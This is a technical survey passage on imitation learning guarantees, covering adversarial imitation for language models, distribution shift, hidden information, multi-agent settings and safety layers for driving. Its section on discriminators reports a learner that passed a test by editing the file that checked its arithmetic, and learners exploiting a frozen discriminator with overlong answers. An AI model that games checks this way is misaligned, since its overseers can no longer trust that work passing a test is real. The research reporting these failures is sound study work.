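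This is the most direct measurement of closeness to human behaviour in these studies, but it is partial. It compares the features one at a time, so a model could write the right number of horror stories and the right number of slow stories without ever writing a slow horror story. The discriminator also used summaries of plot, style and tone, which overlap with the features in the test.

Win rates against the expert also indicate how closely a learner copies, since a perfect copy would win half the time. The combined method's stories won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2%, and RARO's poems won 25%. Both learners' writing is still easy to tell from people's, at least for the models that judged it.

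In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to continue transcripts of 2,207 meetings, including council and parliamentary sessions. The model reads the opening of a meeting and a question about what the group will decide, then writes the next part of the discussion for all the speakers. The discriminator learns to rank the real continuation above several of the model's. When people compared continuations for human-likeness, GLARE's average win rate was 70%, while fine-tuning's was 55%. For progress on the question, the win rates were 66% and 58%. The real continuations did best on both measures.

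Copying people is harder than copying a model in ways that the scores don't show. GPT-5-Chat's answer depends on the text it receives, and a researcher can ask it the same question a hundred times to see how its answers vary. A council's decision also depends on what its members know and want, much of which isn't in the transcript, and the meeting happens only once. A learner can at best match the range of likely continuations, and it has to infer that range from other meetings because it has only one example for each transcript.

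The human demonstrations also come from many people. A learner that matched them perfectly would write like a random member of the group, whereas Taylor and colleagues wanted the answers of one particular human. None of these studies tests whether a learner can imitate one particular person.

### Discriminators that learn style

The differences that a discriminator detects most easily are often the least important. Taylor and colleagues worried about a discriminator that could judge grammar but not content, and something similar happened in Damani and colleagues' bug-repair experiment. When they trained the learner with the discriminator alone, the learner made small edits, as people do, but its repairs were no more likely to work. The size of an edit is visible in the text, so it is easier to judge than whether the edit is correct.

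Fanconi and colleagues found that when the discriminator simply separated expert reasoning from the learner's, its rewards correlated more with format (0.28) than with correctness (0.18). A small Qwen model trained this way solved only 31% of the GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose to 56% when they also labelled the learner's reasoning as a positive example if it reached the same final answer as the expert's. They then added expert reasoning with deliberate errors as negative examples. This hardly changed accuracy, but the correlation with correctness rose to 0.54 and the correlation with format fell to 0.11.

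The method needs no separate answer checker, but it compares final answers, as a checker does for mathematics. Much of the gain therefore comes from information about correctness rather than from imitation. The target also changes, because correct reasoning counts as good even when it looks nothing like the expert's.

Another fix is to limit the discriminator's input. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the learner's stories swung between long and short. Training was more stable when another model first reduced each story to a description of its plot, style and tone.

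*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a method called PARED. Its discriminator takes only eight numbers as input: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another model, the answer's mix of topics, and its length. Despite the title, the demonstrations came from language models, mainly GPT-5.1 writing for adults and for children. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model to the original, excluding ties.

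| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

As on the simulated robots, the adversarial method did best relative to cloning when there were few demonstrations, although the uncertainty ranges for 500 demonstrations overlap. Matching the expert's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings worked better than maximizing them. Training the fine-tuned model only to maximize these ratings gave 73.8%, which was worse than the result without this extra training.

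### Exploitation and instability

A learner can also find answers that score well without resembling the expert's. Ye and colleagues tested this by training a discriminator fully and then freezing it. After about 300 steps, the learner was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, because the frozen discriminator kept scoring them too highly. GAD avoids this by updating the discriminator throughout training.

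A discriminator trained only on the learner's latest answers can forget the tricks that fooled it earlier. Cai and colleagues found that the learner then cycled through a fixed set of these tricks. To address this, they draw half of the discriminator's training examples from a store of all past answers. Without this store, a small model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, and the discriminator eventually labelled every comparison a tie.

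Ma and colleagues add a similar store to GAD. It holds 4,096 recent comparisons, about 16 steps' worth, and supplies half of each discriminator batch. The policy still trains only on fresh answers. Suppose the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the latest learner does the reverse. An ideal discriminator would score A 2.77 higher than B. If recent learners gave the two answers equally often, mixing in their answers reduces the difference to 2.01, so a temporary swing in the learner's behaviour affects the reward less.

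This improved on GAD in all 24 combinations of learner, judge and test set, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average. In one run of each method, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times in GAD. Its average accuracy was slightly higher than in GAD, though, so the steadier training didn't make the learner harder to identify.

The starting point matters too. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the learner first but skipped the discriminator's warm-up, GAD scored 49.0 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, slightly below fine-tuning alone and well below the full method's 50.8. Similarly, in the robot experiments with CoPT-AIL, starting from a cloned policy helped little unless the reward was also pretrained. A discriminator larger than the learner made the results worse, which is consistent with the theoretical argument for limiting its size.

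A discriminator can also protect against mistakes in another reward. In one of Damani and colleagues' tests, the learner could pass by editing the file that checked its arithmetic. Models trained on this check alone after fine-tuning cheated more than 96% of the time, while those trained with both the check and a discriminator cheated about 1% of the time. With the combined method, cheating rose early in training and then fell, probably because the discriminator learned to recognize it as typical of the learner. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini and 10% of them contained cheating, so the learner did not imitate them exactly.

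None of these fixes makes training reliably stable. RARO's poetry scores still fluctuated during training, and Damani and colleagues say their engineering work reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. The largest learner in any of these studies had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models.

### Which guarantees apply to text

The dynamics of text generation are known, so the learner doesn't have to explore to learn the effects of its actions. But the advantage that Xu and colleagues proved for matching with known dynamics depends on different paths leading to the same state, as when a driver leaves the recorded route and later rejoins it. This can't happen in text, because the state includes every token so far. If no demonstration begins with a particular opening, no continuation of that opening will match one either, so exact matching gives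 no guidance on what to write next. The discriminator can help only by generalizing from other texts.

Text generation also has the branching structure that Swamy and colleagues used to show how hard it can be to search for a matching policy. This may be why these methods start from models that already write well and many penalize large departures from the starting model.

Foster and colleagues' bound for log-loss cloning applies to fine-tuning if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. In that case, no adversarial method can do better across all tasks, even with known dynamics. But a model with 3 billion parameters probably can't represent GPT-5-Chat's policy exactly, and adversarial training may help in such cases. Ye and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two methods with a toy expert whose choices cluster around several values and a learner that can form only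 one cluster. Fine-tuning spreads the learner's choices across all the values, including ones the expert rarely picks. GAD concentrates them on a part of the expert's range that the learner can reproduce, as minimizing the reverse KL divergence would.

The theorems in these studies describe ideal discriminators. Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability to the learner's, plus a constant for each prompt. Their proof allows any scoring function and assumes that the expert and the learner both give every answer some probability. Damani and colleagues show that, with an optimal discriminator, their reward corresponds to an f-divergence between descriptions of the answers. Neither result bounds the error of a real network trained on one expert answer per prompt. Huang and colleagues claim no such bound for GLARE,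 and Cai and colleagues leave for future work the question of how many demonstrations RARO needs.

Another gap is that none of these studies proves that its discriminator can express what matters in an answer. The reward class is easy to write down only for PARED, whose discriminator uses the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. If the best such discriminator could do no better than chance, the learner and the expert would have the same average for every term, and the imitation gap would be zero under any weighted sum of the terms. The guarantee would then cover length, topics and another model's ratings, so a false answer that that model rated as helpful would count as good.

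## What happens to the guarantees when conditions change

The theorems for GAIL and for cloning compare the learner with the expert in a single environment with a fixed reward. A different assumption fails when a policy trained on dry roads has to drive on ice, when it has to follow a new route, and when it shares the road with people who have noticed that it always gives way.

| What differs | Example | Assumption that fails |
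|---|---|---|
| States the learner reaches | a clone drifts onto the verge | the recordings cover the states the learner will meet |
| Model class | the network is too simple to drive as the expert does | realizability |
| Dynamics | ice on the road | each action has the same effects as in training |
| Information | the driver sees a mirror and the learner doesn't | the learner's inputs contain what the expert's choices depend on |
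| Task | going straight on instead of turning | the expert was pursuing the goal that now counts |
| Other people | drivers cut in on a car that always yields | everyone else behaves as they did in training |

### What a shift can cost

Suppose conditions change but the reward function stays the same, and the reward for each decision is between 0 and 1. A policy's normalized occupancy measure gives the share of its decisions that falls on each state-action pair. If the new conditions change this measure by a total variation distance of η, the policy's average reward per decision changes by at most η, and its total reward over H decisions changes by at most Hη.

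The expert might also score differently under the new conditions. With η_L for the learner's shift and η_E for the expert's,

gap at deployment ≤ gap in training + H(η_L + η_E).

If neither shift exceeds η, the extra term is at most 2Hη, or at most Hη when the imitator is compared with the expert's score under the old conditions.

Suppose the permitted gap on a 1,000-decision trip is 50 points, and training guarantees a gap of at most 25. The remaining 25 points limit η to 0.0125, so only 12 or 13 decisions in every 1,000 can fall on different state-action pairs. At η = 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing because it allows the loss of all 1,000 points.

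This is the worst case over all rewards, and the actual loss may be smaller. For example, snow-covered hedges along a road change almost every camera image but may not lower the reward. If the true reward is in the reward class, one can replace η with the largest change in average reward over that class, which a discriminator can estimate. But the estimate requires data from the new conditions, which a developer may not have before deployment.

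### The learner's mistakes and the limits of its model

GAIL's occupancy measure already includes the results of its own mistakes, so η is zero if deployment takes place in the training environment. Cloning trains only on the expert's states. How much this matters depends on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert ever visits the states the learner drifts into. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* uses these two conditions to define three regimes.

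| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Loss under cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | shrinks to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, at least occasionally | order εμCH, or εH² if that is smaller |
| Hard | no | not always | order εH² |

Here ε is the clone's error rate in the expert's states, and μ is the recoverability constant, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of the learner's visits to the expert's, as in the bound for CoPT-AIL. With H = 1,000, ε = 0.001, μ = 2 and C = 10, the loss is at most 20 points in the Goldilocks regime but can be all 1,000 in the hard regime.

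A simulator can remove the factor C without further help from the expert. The paper's method, ALICE, runs the learner in simulation to see which states it reaches, then gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. If the learner makes 4% of its decisions on the verge and the expert made 0.1% of its decisions there, each recorded decision on the verge counts 40 times. The bound becomes εμH, or 2 points in the example, although ε now measures the reweighted error and may be harder to keep small. The analysis also assumes unlimited data. In practice, a few recordings from the verge would receive much of the total weight.

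The paper argues that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime but that the standard benchmarks are easy. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496, and slightly outscored the expert on HalfCheetah. This left almost nothing for reweighting to improve. Cloning had performed poorly in some earlier papers, including Ho and Ermon's, but it did better when the researchers repeated the experiments with stronger optimization and different models.

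In the hard regime, according to the paper, only repeated access to the expert can prevent errors from compounding. This is compatible with GAIL's linear bound, which takes the learner's mismatch on its own trips as given. A learner that can't represent the expert may be unable to make that mismatch small.

If the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, the guarantee for reward matching weakens from a gap of at most 2Δ_N to one of at most κ + 2Δ_N. Here Δ_N is the largest error in estimating the expert's total reward from N demonstrations, and κ is the gap between the expert and the closest policy the learner can represent, measured under the reward in the class that makes this gap largest. That closest policy differs from the demonstrations by at most κ + Δ_N. The learner matches the demonstrations at least as well, so it differs from them by at most κ + Δ_N and from the expert by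 at most κ + 2Δ_N.

More demonstrations shrink Δ_N but leave κ unchanged. However, a developer can often detect the problem because the discriminator can still distinguish the learner from the demonstrations at the end of training. For rewards in the class, the gap is at most the largest difference the discriminator could find plus Δ_N. A real discriminator may miss that largest difference, so finding only a small one doesn't prove that the match is close.

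### Different dynamics

Ice changes the effects of the driver's actions. Suppose the probability that an action has a different outcome than it would have had in training is at most α. After t decisions, the chance that at least one outcome has differed is at most αt. This bound averages about αH/2 over a trip, so η can be that large and the learner can lose up to αH²/2 points. On the 1,000-decision trip, keeping this loss to 25 points requires α to be at most 0.00005, or one different outcome every 20 trips.

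The quadratic growth comes from assuming that the learner never recovers. If no unexpected outcome lowers its score by more than 5 points, the loss is at most 5αH. In that case, α can be as large as 0.005, which is five different outcomes per trip.

When dynamics change a lot, the learner has to retrain. GAIL leaves little to retrain with, because its reward comes from the discriminator. After a successful run, the discriminator's output is near 0.5 everywhere, so the reward is nearly constant and contains almost no information about the task. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which was designed to learn a reward that would still produce the right behaviour in a changed environment.

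A reward can mix what the expert wants with how the training environment works, which is an obstacle when conditions change. For example, a reward might add points for getting closer to the destination and subtract corresponding points for moving away. These points don't change which route is best. But a learner that attaches rewards to actions may record that turning left at the church is worth 5 points. If roadworks later make the left road a dead end, the learned reward will still give 5 points for turning left.

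AIRL's discriminator therefore learns a score made of two parts,

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h can account for rewards given for progress. After training, one discards h and uses g as the reward to train a new policy in the new environment.

Fu and colleagues prove that this kind of reward transfers to any dynamics under four conditions. Both the true reward and the learned reward must depend only on the state, and training must have found a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Chains of links must also connect all the environment's states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Conversely, they prove that a reward that works under all dynamics can't depend on the action. A driver who dislikes pressing the brake hard, whatever the car then does, doesn't meet the conditions, because the driver's reward depends on the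 action.

In one test, researchers trained a four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained with AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and crawl forwards, scoring 130. GAIL's original policy scored −59 and didn't move forward. The comparison favours AIRL because its policy was trained on the new body, while GAIL's was not. Training on the true reward scored 316, so AIRL's reward was still a far from perfect substitute for it.

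Restricting the reward to states also made ordinary imitation worse on some tasks. On the unchanged HalfCheetah task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 without the restriction.

The condition on linked states has turned out to be too weak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample with three states, in which the middle state leads to any of the three with equal probability and the learner can never leave the outer two. All the states are linked, but AIRL can't recover the reward. They propose a different condition,

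rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. This amounts to requiring that there be only one region which the expert, once inside, never leaves. Zhang and colleagues expect most real environments to satisfy it, but note that nobody can check this when the dynamics are unknown.

Even together, the two conditions are not enough if outcomes are random whatever action is taken. If a shuttle moves at random between three stops regardless of what its driver does, all the stops are linked and the rank is 2, as required, but nobody can infer from the driver's actions which stop the driver prefers. Fu and colleagues state their result on recovering the exact reward only for deterministic environments, which excludes this case.

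The training algorithm also matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that if training includes an entropy bonus, the learned reward contains a term that depends on the old policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward without the bonus and adding the bonus only when retraining in the new environment.

### Practising in the wrong environment

Retraining on a real icy road is dangerous, so a developer may prefer to train in a simulator that doesn't quite match it. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this problem called DARAIL.

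DARAIL builds on an earlier method, DARC, which adjusts the reward in the simulator to train a policy whose trajectories there resemble optimal trajectories in the target environment. The same policy may fail in the target environment, where its actions have different effects. DARAIL therefore uses the simulated trajectories as demonstrations and trains a second policy to reproduce their sequences of states under the target's dynamics. This second policy still trains almost entirely in the simulator. DARAIL weights each simulated transition by its probability in the target environment divided by its probability in the simulator. It estimates these weights using a small amount of target data, about 1% as much as the simulated data.

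The table shows results for three simulated robots when gravity in the target environment was 1.5 times as strong as in the simulator.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARC's policy in the simulator | 4,897 | 2,170 | 4,130 |
| The same policy in the target | 653 | 1,587 | 257 |
| Imitation alone, in the target | 2,666 | 990 | 525 |
| DARAIL, in the target | 4,093 | 3,472 | 4,409 |
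| Policy trained for the target | 6,894 | 5,320 | 4,254 |

Under stronger gravity, DARC's policy lost over 90% of its score on Walker2d. DARAIL recovered the loss, but imitation alone did not. Unlike imitation alone, DARAIL also uses the true reward, which it can observe in the simulator. Someone imitating a human driver usually has no such reward, so the result for imitation alone is a better guide to that case.

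Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on DARAIL's loss that depends on W, the largest weight. The part of the bound due to limited samples contains the factor (6W + 1)/√m, where m is the number of demonstrations. W is 1 when the dynamics are identical. If it rises to 10, keeping this factor the same requires about 76 times as many demonstrations. If the target environment can produce an outcome that the simulator never does, W is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Guo and colleagues capped the weights at 100 in their experiments.

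### Inputs that mislead the learner

A learner can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but reverses cause and effect.

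A driver who makes 1,000 decisions on a trip and stops ten times, braking for 20 decisions at each stop, brakes for 200 of them. A clone that repeats the last action is wrong only when braking starts or ends, which happens 20 times per trip, so its error rate on the recordings is 2%. On the road it never starts to brake, so it gets all 200 braking decisions wrong.

de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two networks to drive in a video game. The network that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than the one that couldn't. When the two networks drove, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

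Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset the expert uses. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, or about 2 quadrillion for the 51 inputs in the highway experiments of Kuefler and colleagues. The search fits a simple model to the results of a few trials so that it doesn't have to test every subset. Each trial requires either the expert's advice or the true reward for an episode, and standard GAIL has access to neither.

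*Feedback in Imitation Learning* rejects the causal explanation. It argues that the learner can see every relevant variable, so cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data, full coverage of the states and a rich enough model. It instead attributes the problem to ordinary distribution shift. The clone relies on an input that predicts the expert's actions well, and its own actions then change that input. Both explanations describe the same failure on the road, but the causal one leads to identifying the true causes, while the distribution-shift one leads to correcting for the states the learner actually reaches.

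The previous action causes this problem so often that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only this case, with a method that learns from recordings alone. GAIL addresses the problem more directly, because its discriminator can easily distinguish trips in which the car never brakes from human trips.

Practice doesn't expose every false cue, however. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl may locate the cup by looking at the bowl. The robot's own actions don't separate the two before it reaches for the cup, so it can practise indefinitely in the same kitchen without discovering the mistake. Its occupancy measure may match the expert's perfectly as long as the bowl stays next to the cup.

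Moving the bowl before practice would reveal the error. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses such changes to the starting state to decide which inputs to hide from the learner, without asking the expert or observing the reward. The method may leave in a misleading input, but under its assumptions it is guaranteed not to remove one that influences the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of where people look to train the learner to attend to the same parts of the image.

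### Information that only the expert has

No choice of inputs will help if the learner never receives the information it needs. For example, a driver may have heard on the radio which road is closed. The learner may still be able to work this out from what happens on the trip, but cloning can prevent that.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which one of five levers is correct throughout each episode. The expert knows which lever it is and usually pulls it. The learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull, so its first pull is a guess.

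Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is right 70% of the time. The learner guesses lever A and gets negative feedback. From the feedback alone, the probability that A is correct falls from 20% to about 10%. But a learner trained by cloning treats its own past actions as the expert's, and an expert would rarely pull A unless it were correct, so the learner's estimate rises to 79%. The learner pulls A again, counts this as further evidence for A, and usually keeps pulling A indefinitely.

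Latching occurs when a clone treats its own pulls as evidence. In one setting where this happened, the clone was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 pulls, no better than chance. A learner that did not treat its own pulls as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Small changes in the noise could switch cloning from success to failure, so latching is hard to predict.

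Swamy and colleagues prove bounds on the average gap per decision as episodes become very long. For GAIL and other methods that match rewards, the average gap is at most the mismatch remaining late in the episode. For DAgger, it is at most that late mismatch multiplied by the recoverability constant μ. For cloning, the bound adds up the mismatches at every decision, including early ones. In some tasks, early mistakes do cause a permanent loss.

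This guarantee for GAIL requires that the hidden fact stay the same throughout the episode and that the history eventually reveal it. The learner must also have enough memory to use that history and be able to reduce its late mismatch to nearly zero. The theorem does not cover, for example, a glance in the mirror that affects a single decision and leaves no trace in the history.

The average gap also doesn't show how much the learner loses early on, while it is still learning. If it loses one point at each of the first 100 decisions and none afterwards, its average gap is 0.1 over 1,000 decisions and 0.001 over 100,000. Whether the early losses are acceptable depends on what those 100 decisions involve.

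Swamy and colleagues tested cloning and DAgger, but not GAIL, on simulated robots. When they hid the target running speed from the learner, access to the last five steps made cloning worse but did not harm DAgger in the same way.

Hidden facts can also affect both the actions and their results in ways that the expert doesn't see. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner that can't see the calendar may conclude that higher prices cause higher sales. One way to separate the effects is to use an instrumental variable, which here is something that affects sales only through prices, such as the cost of fuel.

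Shao studies imitation with hidden variables that the expert can partly observe. The learner should use its history to infer what the expert knew, but should not copy actions that only reflect noise. Shao writes this as equations in which certain prediction errors must average to zero, and derives an algorithm with a guarantee on the imitation gap. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the hidden variables affect the data, which can't be fully confirmed from recordings that omit those variables.

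### A new task

When the goal changes, the original guarantee can still hold but be useless. If every demonstration shows a car turning left or right at a junction, a good copy will also turn left or right. If the reward is then changed to favour going straight on, the copy and the recorded expert both score badly, so the imitation gap is still small.

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a driving simulator to test imitation when the goal changes. Their imitation baseline was more capable than any real imitator, because it had the exact policies behind the demonstrations and could choose the best one for each new goal. It did very well when the goals matched those in the demonstrations. When the demonstrations contained only turns and the new goal was to go straight, it scored far below their own method, CoCoRL.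 They did not test GAIL, but it could at best have copied the same policies.

CoCoRL is given the new goal as a reward and infers only the safety limits from the demonstrations. It assumes each limit applies to a weighted sum of known features, such as speeding and close approaches to other cars. If one safe driver averages 4 close approaches per trip and another averages 10, a policy that averages 7 is also safe if its other feature totals are also halfway between theirs. More generally, any policy is safe if its totals are a weighted average of those in the safe demonstrations. CoCoRL searches for the highest-scoring policy within this set.

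This guarantee can also hold when the dynamics change. The limits apply to feature totals, so a policy whose totals are permitted in the new environment is safe there, regardless of the road surface or how other cars drive. In a test that replaced defensive surrounding drivers with aggressive ones, CoCoRL stayed within its limits, while the imitation baseline became unsafe.

The guarantee covers average totals, not individual trips, and holds only if the demonstrations are safe and the features are right. It can also be restrictive. In the driving tests, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to score well, and the car stopped before the junction when the search found no permitted policy.

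Inferring a reward from the demonstrations and adding it to the new goal worked less well. The resulting policies usually avoided crashes but often broke speed limits or drove too close to other cars. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a penalty strong enough to enforce a limit under one goal may be too weak under another.

A learner can handle new goals better if it receives the goal as an input and trains on many examples, as Waymo's route-following policies did. But none of the imitation bounds guarantees this improvement.

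### Other people who react

An imitation guarantee for a driving policy treats other drivers as part of the environment. Where two lanes merge, people may take turns because anyone who jumps the queue gets blocked. If nobody jumps the queue in the recordings, the learner has no examples of blocking. It can then match the recorded occupancy measure exactly and still let in every driver who jumps the queue, and other drivers will eventually learn that they can get ahead of it this way.

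*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies the problem for experts in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The Nash gap measures how much a single agent could gain by departing from the copied policies. The paper adapts an earlier example to show that this gap can be proportional to the effective horizon, even when the copies match the experts' occupancy measure perfectly. This can happen because the match does not restrict what the copies do in states the experts never visit.

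If the experts visit every state, matching their states and actions exactly makes the Nash gap zero. Matching only the states can leave a large gap. In one cooperative game with three states, two agents visit each state exactly as often as the experts do but choose actions that don't fit together. With an effective horizon of 1,000, their Nash gap is at least 1,667 points out of a possible 2,000.

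Real learners match the demonstrated behaviour only approximately, which makes the Nash gap harder to assess. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, even with full knowledge of the rules and rewards, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

A usable bound exists if each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do. For n cloned agents, the Nash gap is then at most

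2nε / (1−γ)²,

where ε is the average absolute difference in action probabilities, summed over the possible actions, for the worst-copied agent. With two agents and an effective horizon of 1,000, keeping the gap below 50 points requires ε to be below about 1 in 80,000. In other games, the bound has an extra term for how much an agent's best response changes when the others' policies change slightly.

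Traffic rarely meets the condition for the simpler bound, because whether a driver should merge depends on whether the car behind will slow down. Protecting a driver model trained by imitation at the merge would require demonstrations of how people respond to queue-jumpers, including in situations that their usual response prevents.

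## Guarantees strong enough for safety-critical use

Most bounds for imitation learning limit how much worse the learner does than the expert on average. When one mistake can kill someone, the average matters less than how often the worst outcomes occur. A learner can satisfy an average-case bound and still cause far more disasters than the person it copies.

### Averages and rare disasters

Suppose a human driver has a serious crash once in a million trips, and the learner's distribution of whole trips differs from the driver's by at most 0.01 in total variation. Even a match this close allows the probability of any event, such as a serious crash, to be up to 0.01 higher for the learner than for the driver. The learner could therefore crash on about one trip in a hundred, 10,000 times as often as the driver.

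A bound on the imitation gap has the same weakness, because a small average loss can come from a few disastrous trips. If the reward is 1 for a trip without a crash and 0 otherwise, the gap is the extra probability of a crash, and Foster and colleagues' bound for log-loss cloning applies with R = 1. But with a deterministic expert, 1,000 states and two actions, the bound requires about 5.6 billion demonstrations to guarantee a gap of at most one in a million.

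Demonstrations contain little information about rare events. If the true crash rate is p, the chance that N independent trips are all crash-free is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so N safe trips show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 3/N. A thousand safe trips are compatible with a crash on one trip in 333, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million safe trips. The same calculation applies to test drives of the trained imitator.

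The reverse divergence, KL(learner ‖ expert), limits rare events more tightly. If it is at most 0.01 between the distributions over whole trips, the learner crashes on at most about one trip in 640. This limit falls slowly as the human gets safer, and is still about one in 1,260 for a driver who crashes once in a billion trips. It reaches zero only for events that the human never causes.

The standard of zero significant mistakes that Taylor and colleagues discussed is far stricter than any of these limits.

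### Training against the worst episodes

A modest step in that direction is to train on the bad episodes as well as the average. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, ran GAIL's policies and the experts for 250 episodes each on two simulated robots, Hopper and Humanoid, and found that GAIL had very bad episodes more often. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds a penalty for the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk. If Z is the total cost of an episode and α = 0.9, it is the smallest value, over all thresholds ν, of

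ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α).

The best ν is the cost at which the worst tenth begins. Training adjusts ν together with the policy. The learner has no access to the true cost, so Z comes from the discriminator's outputs.

The table gives the average true score in the worst tenth of episodes.

| Simulated body | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
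| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL did better than GAIL on all five tasks and better than the expert on three. On those three, it copies the expert less faithfully because it leaves out the expert's worst episodes, but someone who cares about safety would probably welcome that.

The evidence is limited, though. Santara and colleagues ran 50 episodes per policy, so each average over the worst tenth covers about five episodes. Their GAIL baseline also looks weak. On Humanoid, it scored below 2,641 in its worst tenth of episodes, whereas Ho and Ermon's GAIL policy, trained on the same number of demonstrations, consistently scored above 10,000.

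No theorem guarantees that RAIL limits rare disasters, and raising α would not provide such a guarantee. Targeting the worst one in a million episodes would require millions of practice episodes for each estimate, but a GAIL run of 25 million decisions contains only about 25,000 episodes of 1,000 decisions each. The learner also has to practise, so without a simulator it causes real accidents during training.

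### Blocking unsafe actions

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, don't try to learn the disaster rate from data. In their method, FAGIL, the policy proposes an action, and a safety layer replaces it if a program can't prove it safe. An action counts as safe if the car would still have some manoeuvre that avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do, within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration. Let d(s) be positive if the car has collided in state s, and zero or negative otherwise. The test is whether

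w(s,a) = min over the car's later plans of [max over the others' behaviour and all later times of d]

is zero or less.

Steering and acceleration can take infinitely many values, so the program divides them into boxes and tests the centre of each. Suppose w is −2 at the centre and can rise by at most 4 for each unit of change in the action. Then w can't exceed 0 within half a unit of the centre, so every action in that range is safe. The layer moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe box. The program also stores the escape manoeuvre that proved the last action safe, and carries it out if it finds no safe box at the next decision. The car therefore stays safe for the whole episode if the first decision has a safe option and the assumptions about other drivers hold.

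A developer could train GAIL as usual and attach the layer afterwards, which takes less computing. Geiger and Straehle show how this can spoil the imitation. In their example, the human always keeps the same distance from the car in front. The learner occasionally gets too close but has learned to drop back. The added layer prevents it from getting too close by sending the car onto the side strip, where the learner has never practised, and the car stays there.

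If the learner starts to get too close at one decision in 10,000, it ends up on the side strip on about 10% of 1,000-decision trips and loses about half the points on each of those trips. This lowers its average score by nearly 50 points per trip. Without the layer, the same lapses might lower the average by a fraction of a point.

In general, if ε is the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's state-action frequencies before the layer is added, the gap afterwards can be of order εH². When the layer is part of training, ε already includes the layer's effects, and the gap is at most 2εH for costs between 0 and 1. The comparison assumes that the expert always acts safely and that training with the layer reaches an equally small ε, which may be harder.

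Geiger and Straehle tested the method on about 1,500 car trajectories that drones filmed on a straight stretch of highway. The learner controlled one car while the others followed their recorded paths. These are the results for the more flexible of the two policy types they tried.

| Method | Position error over 4 seconds (GAIL = 100) | Episodes with a crash or departure from the road |
|---|---|---|
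| GAIL | 100 | 11% |
| GAIL with penalties for collisions | 120 | 11% |
| GAIL with the layer added afterwards | 134 | 0% |
| FAGIL | 130 | 0% |

The layer removed the crashes but increased the position error by 30%. Training with it helped only slightly. This is consistent with the theory because errors grow quadratically only in the worst case and have little time to build up in 4 seconds.

The zeros in the table mainly confirm that the program works as designed. Geiger and Straehle removed cars once they were behind the learner, left out starting positions that were already unsafe, and simulated a car with simplified motion. On a real road, the proof holds only if its assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drivers are correct. The worst-case calculation can also make the car overcautious, because it forbids gaps in which people often drive safely. The number of boxes also becomes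 unmanageable with more controls. Ten divisions per control give 100 boxes for a car with two controls, and 10¹⁷ for the Humanoid robot with 17.

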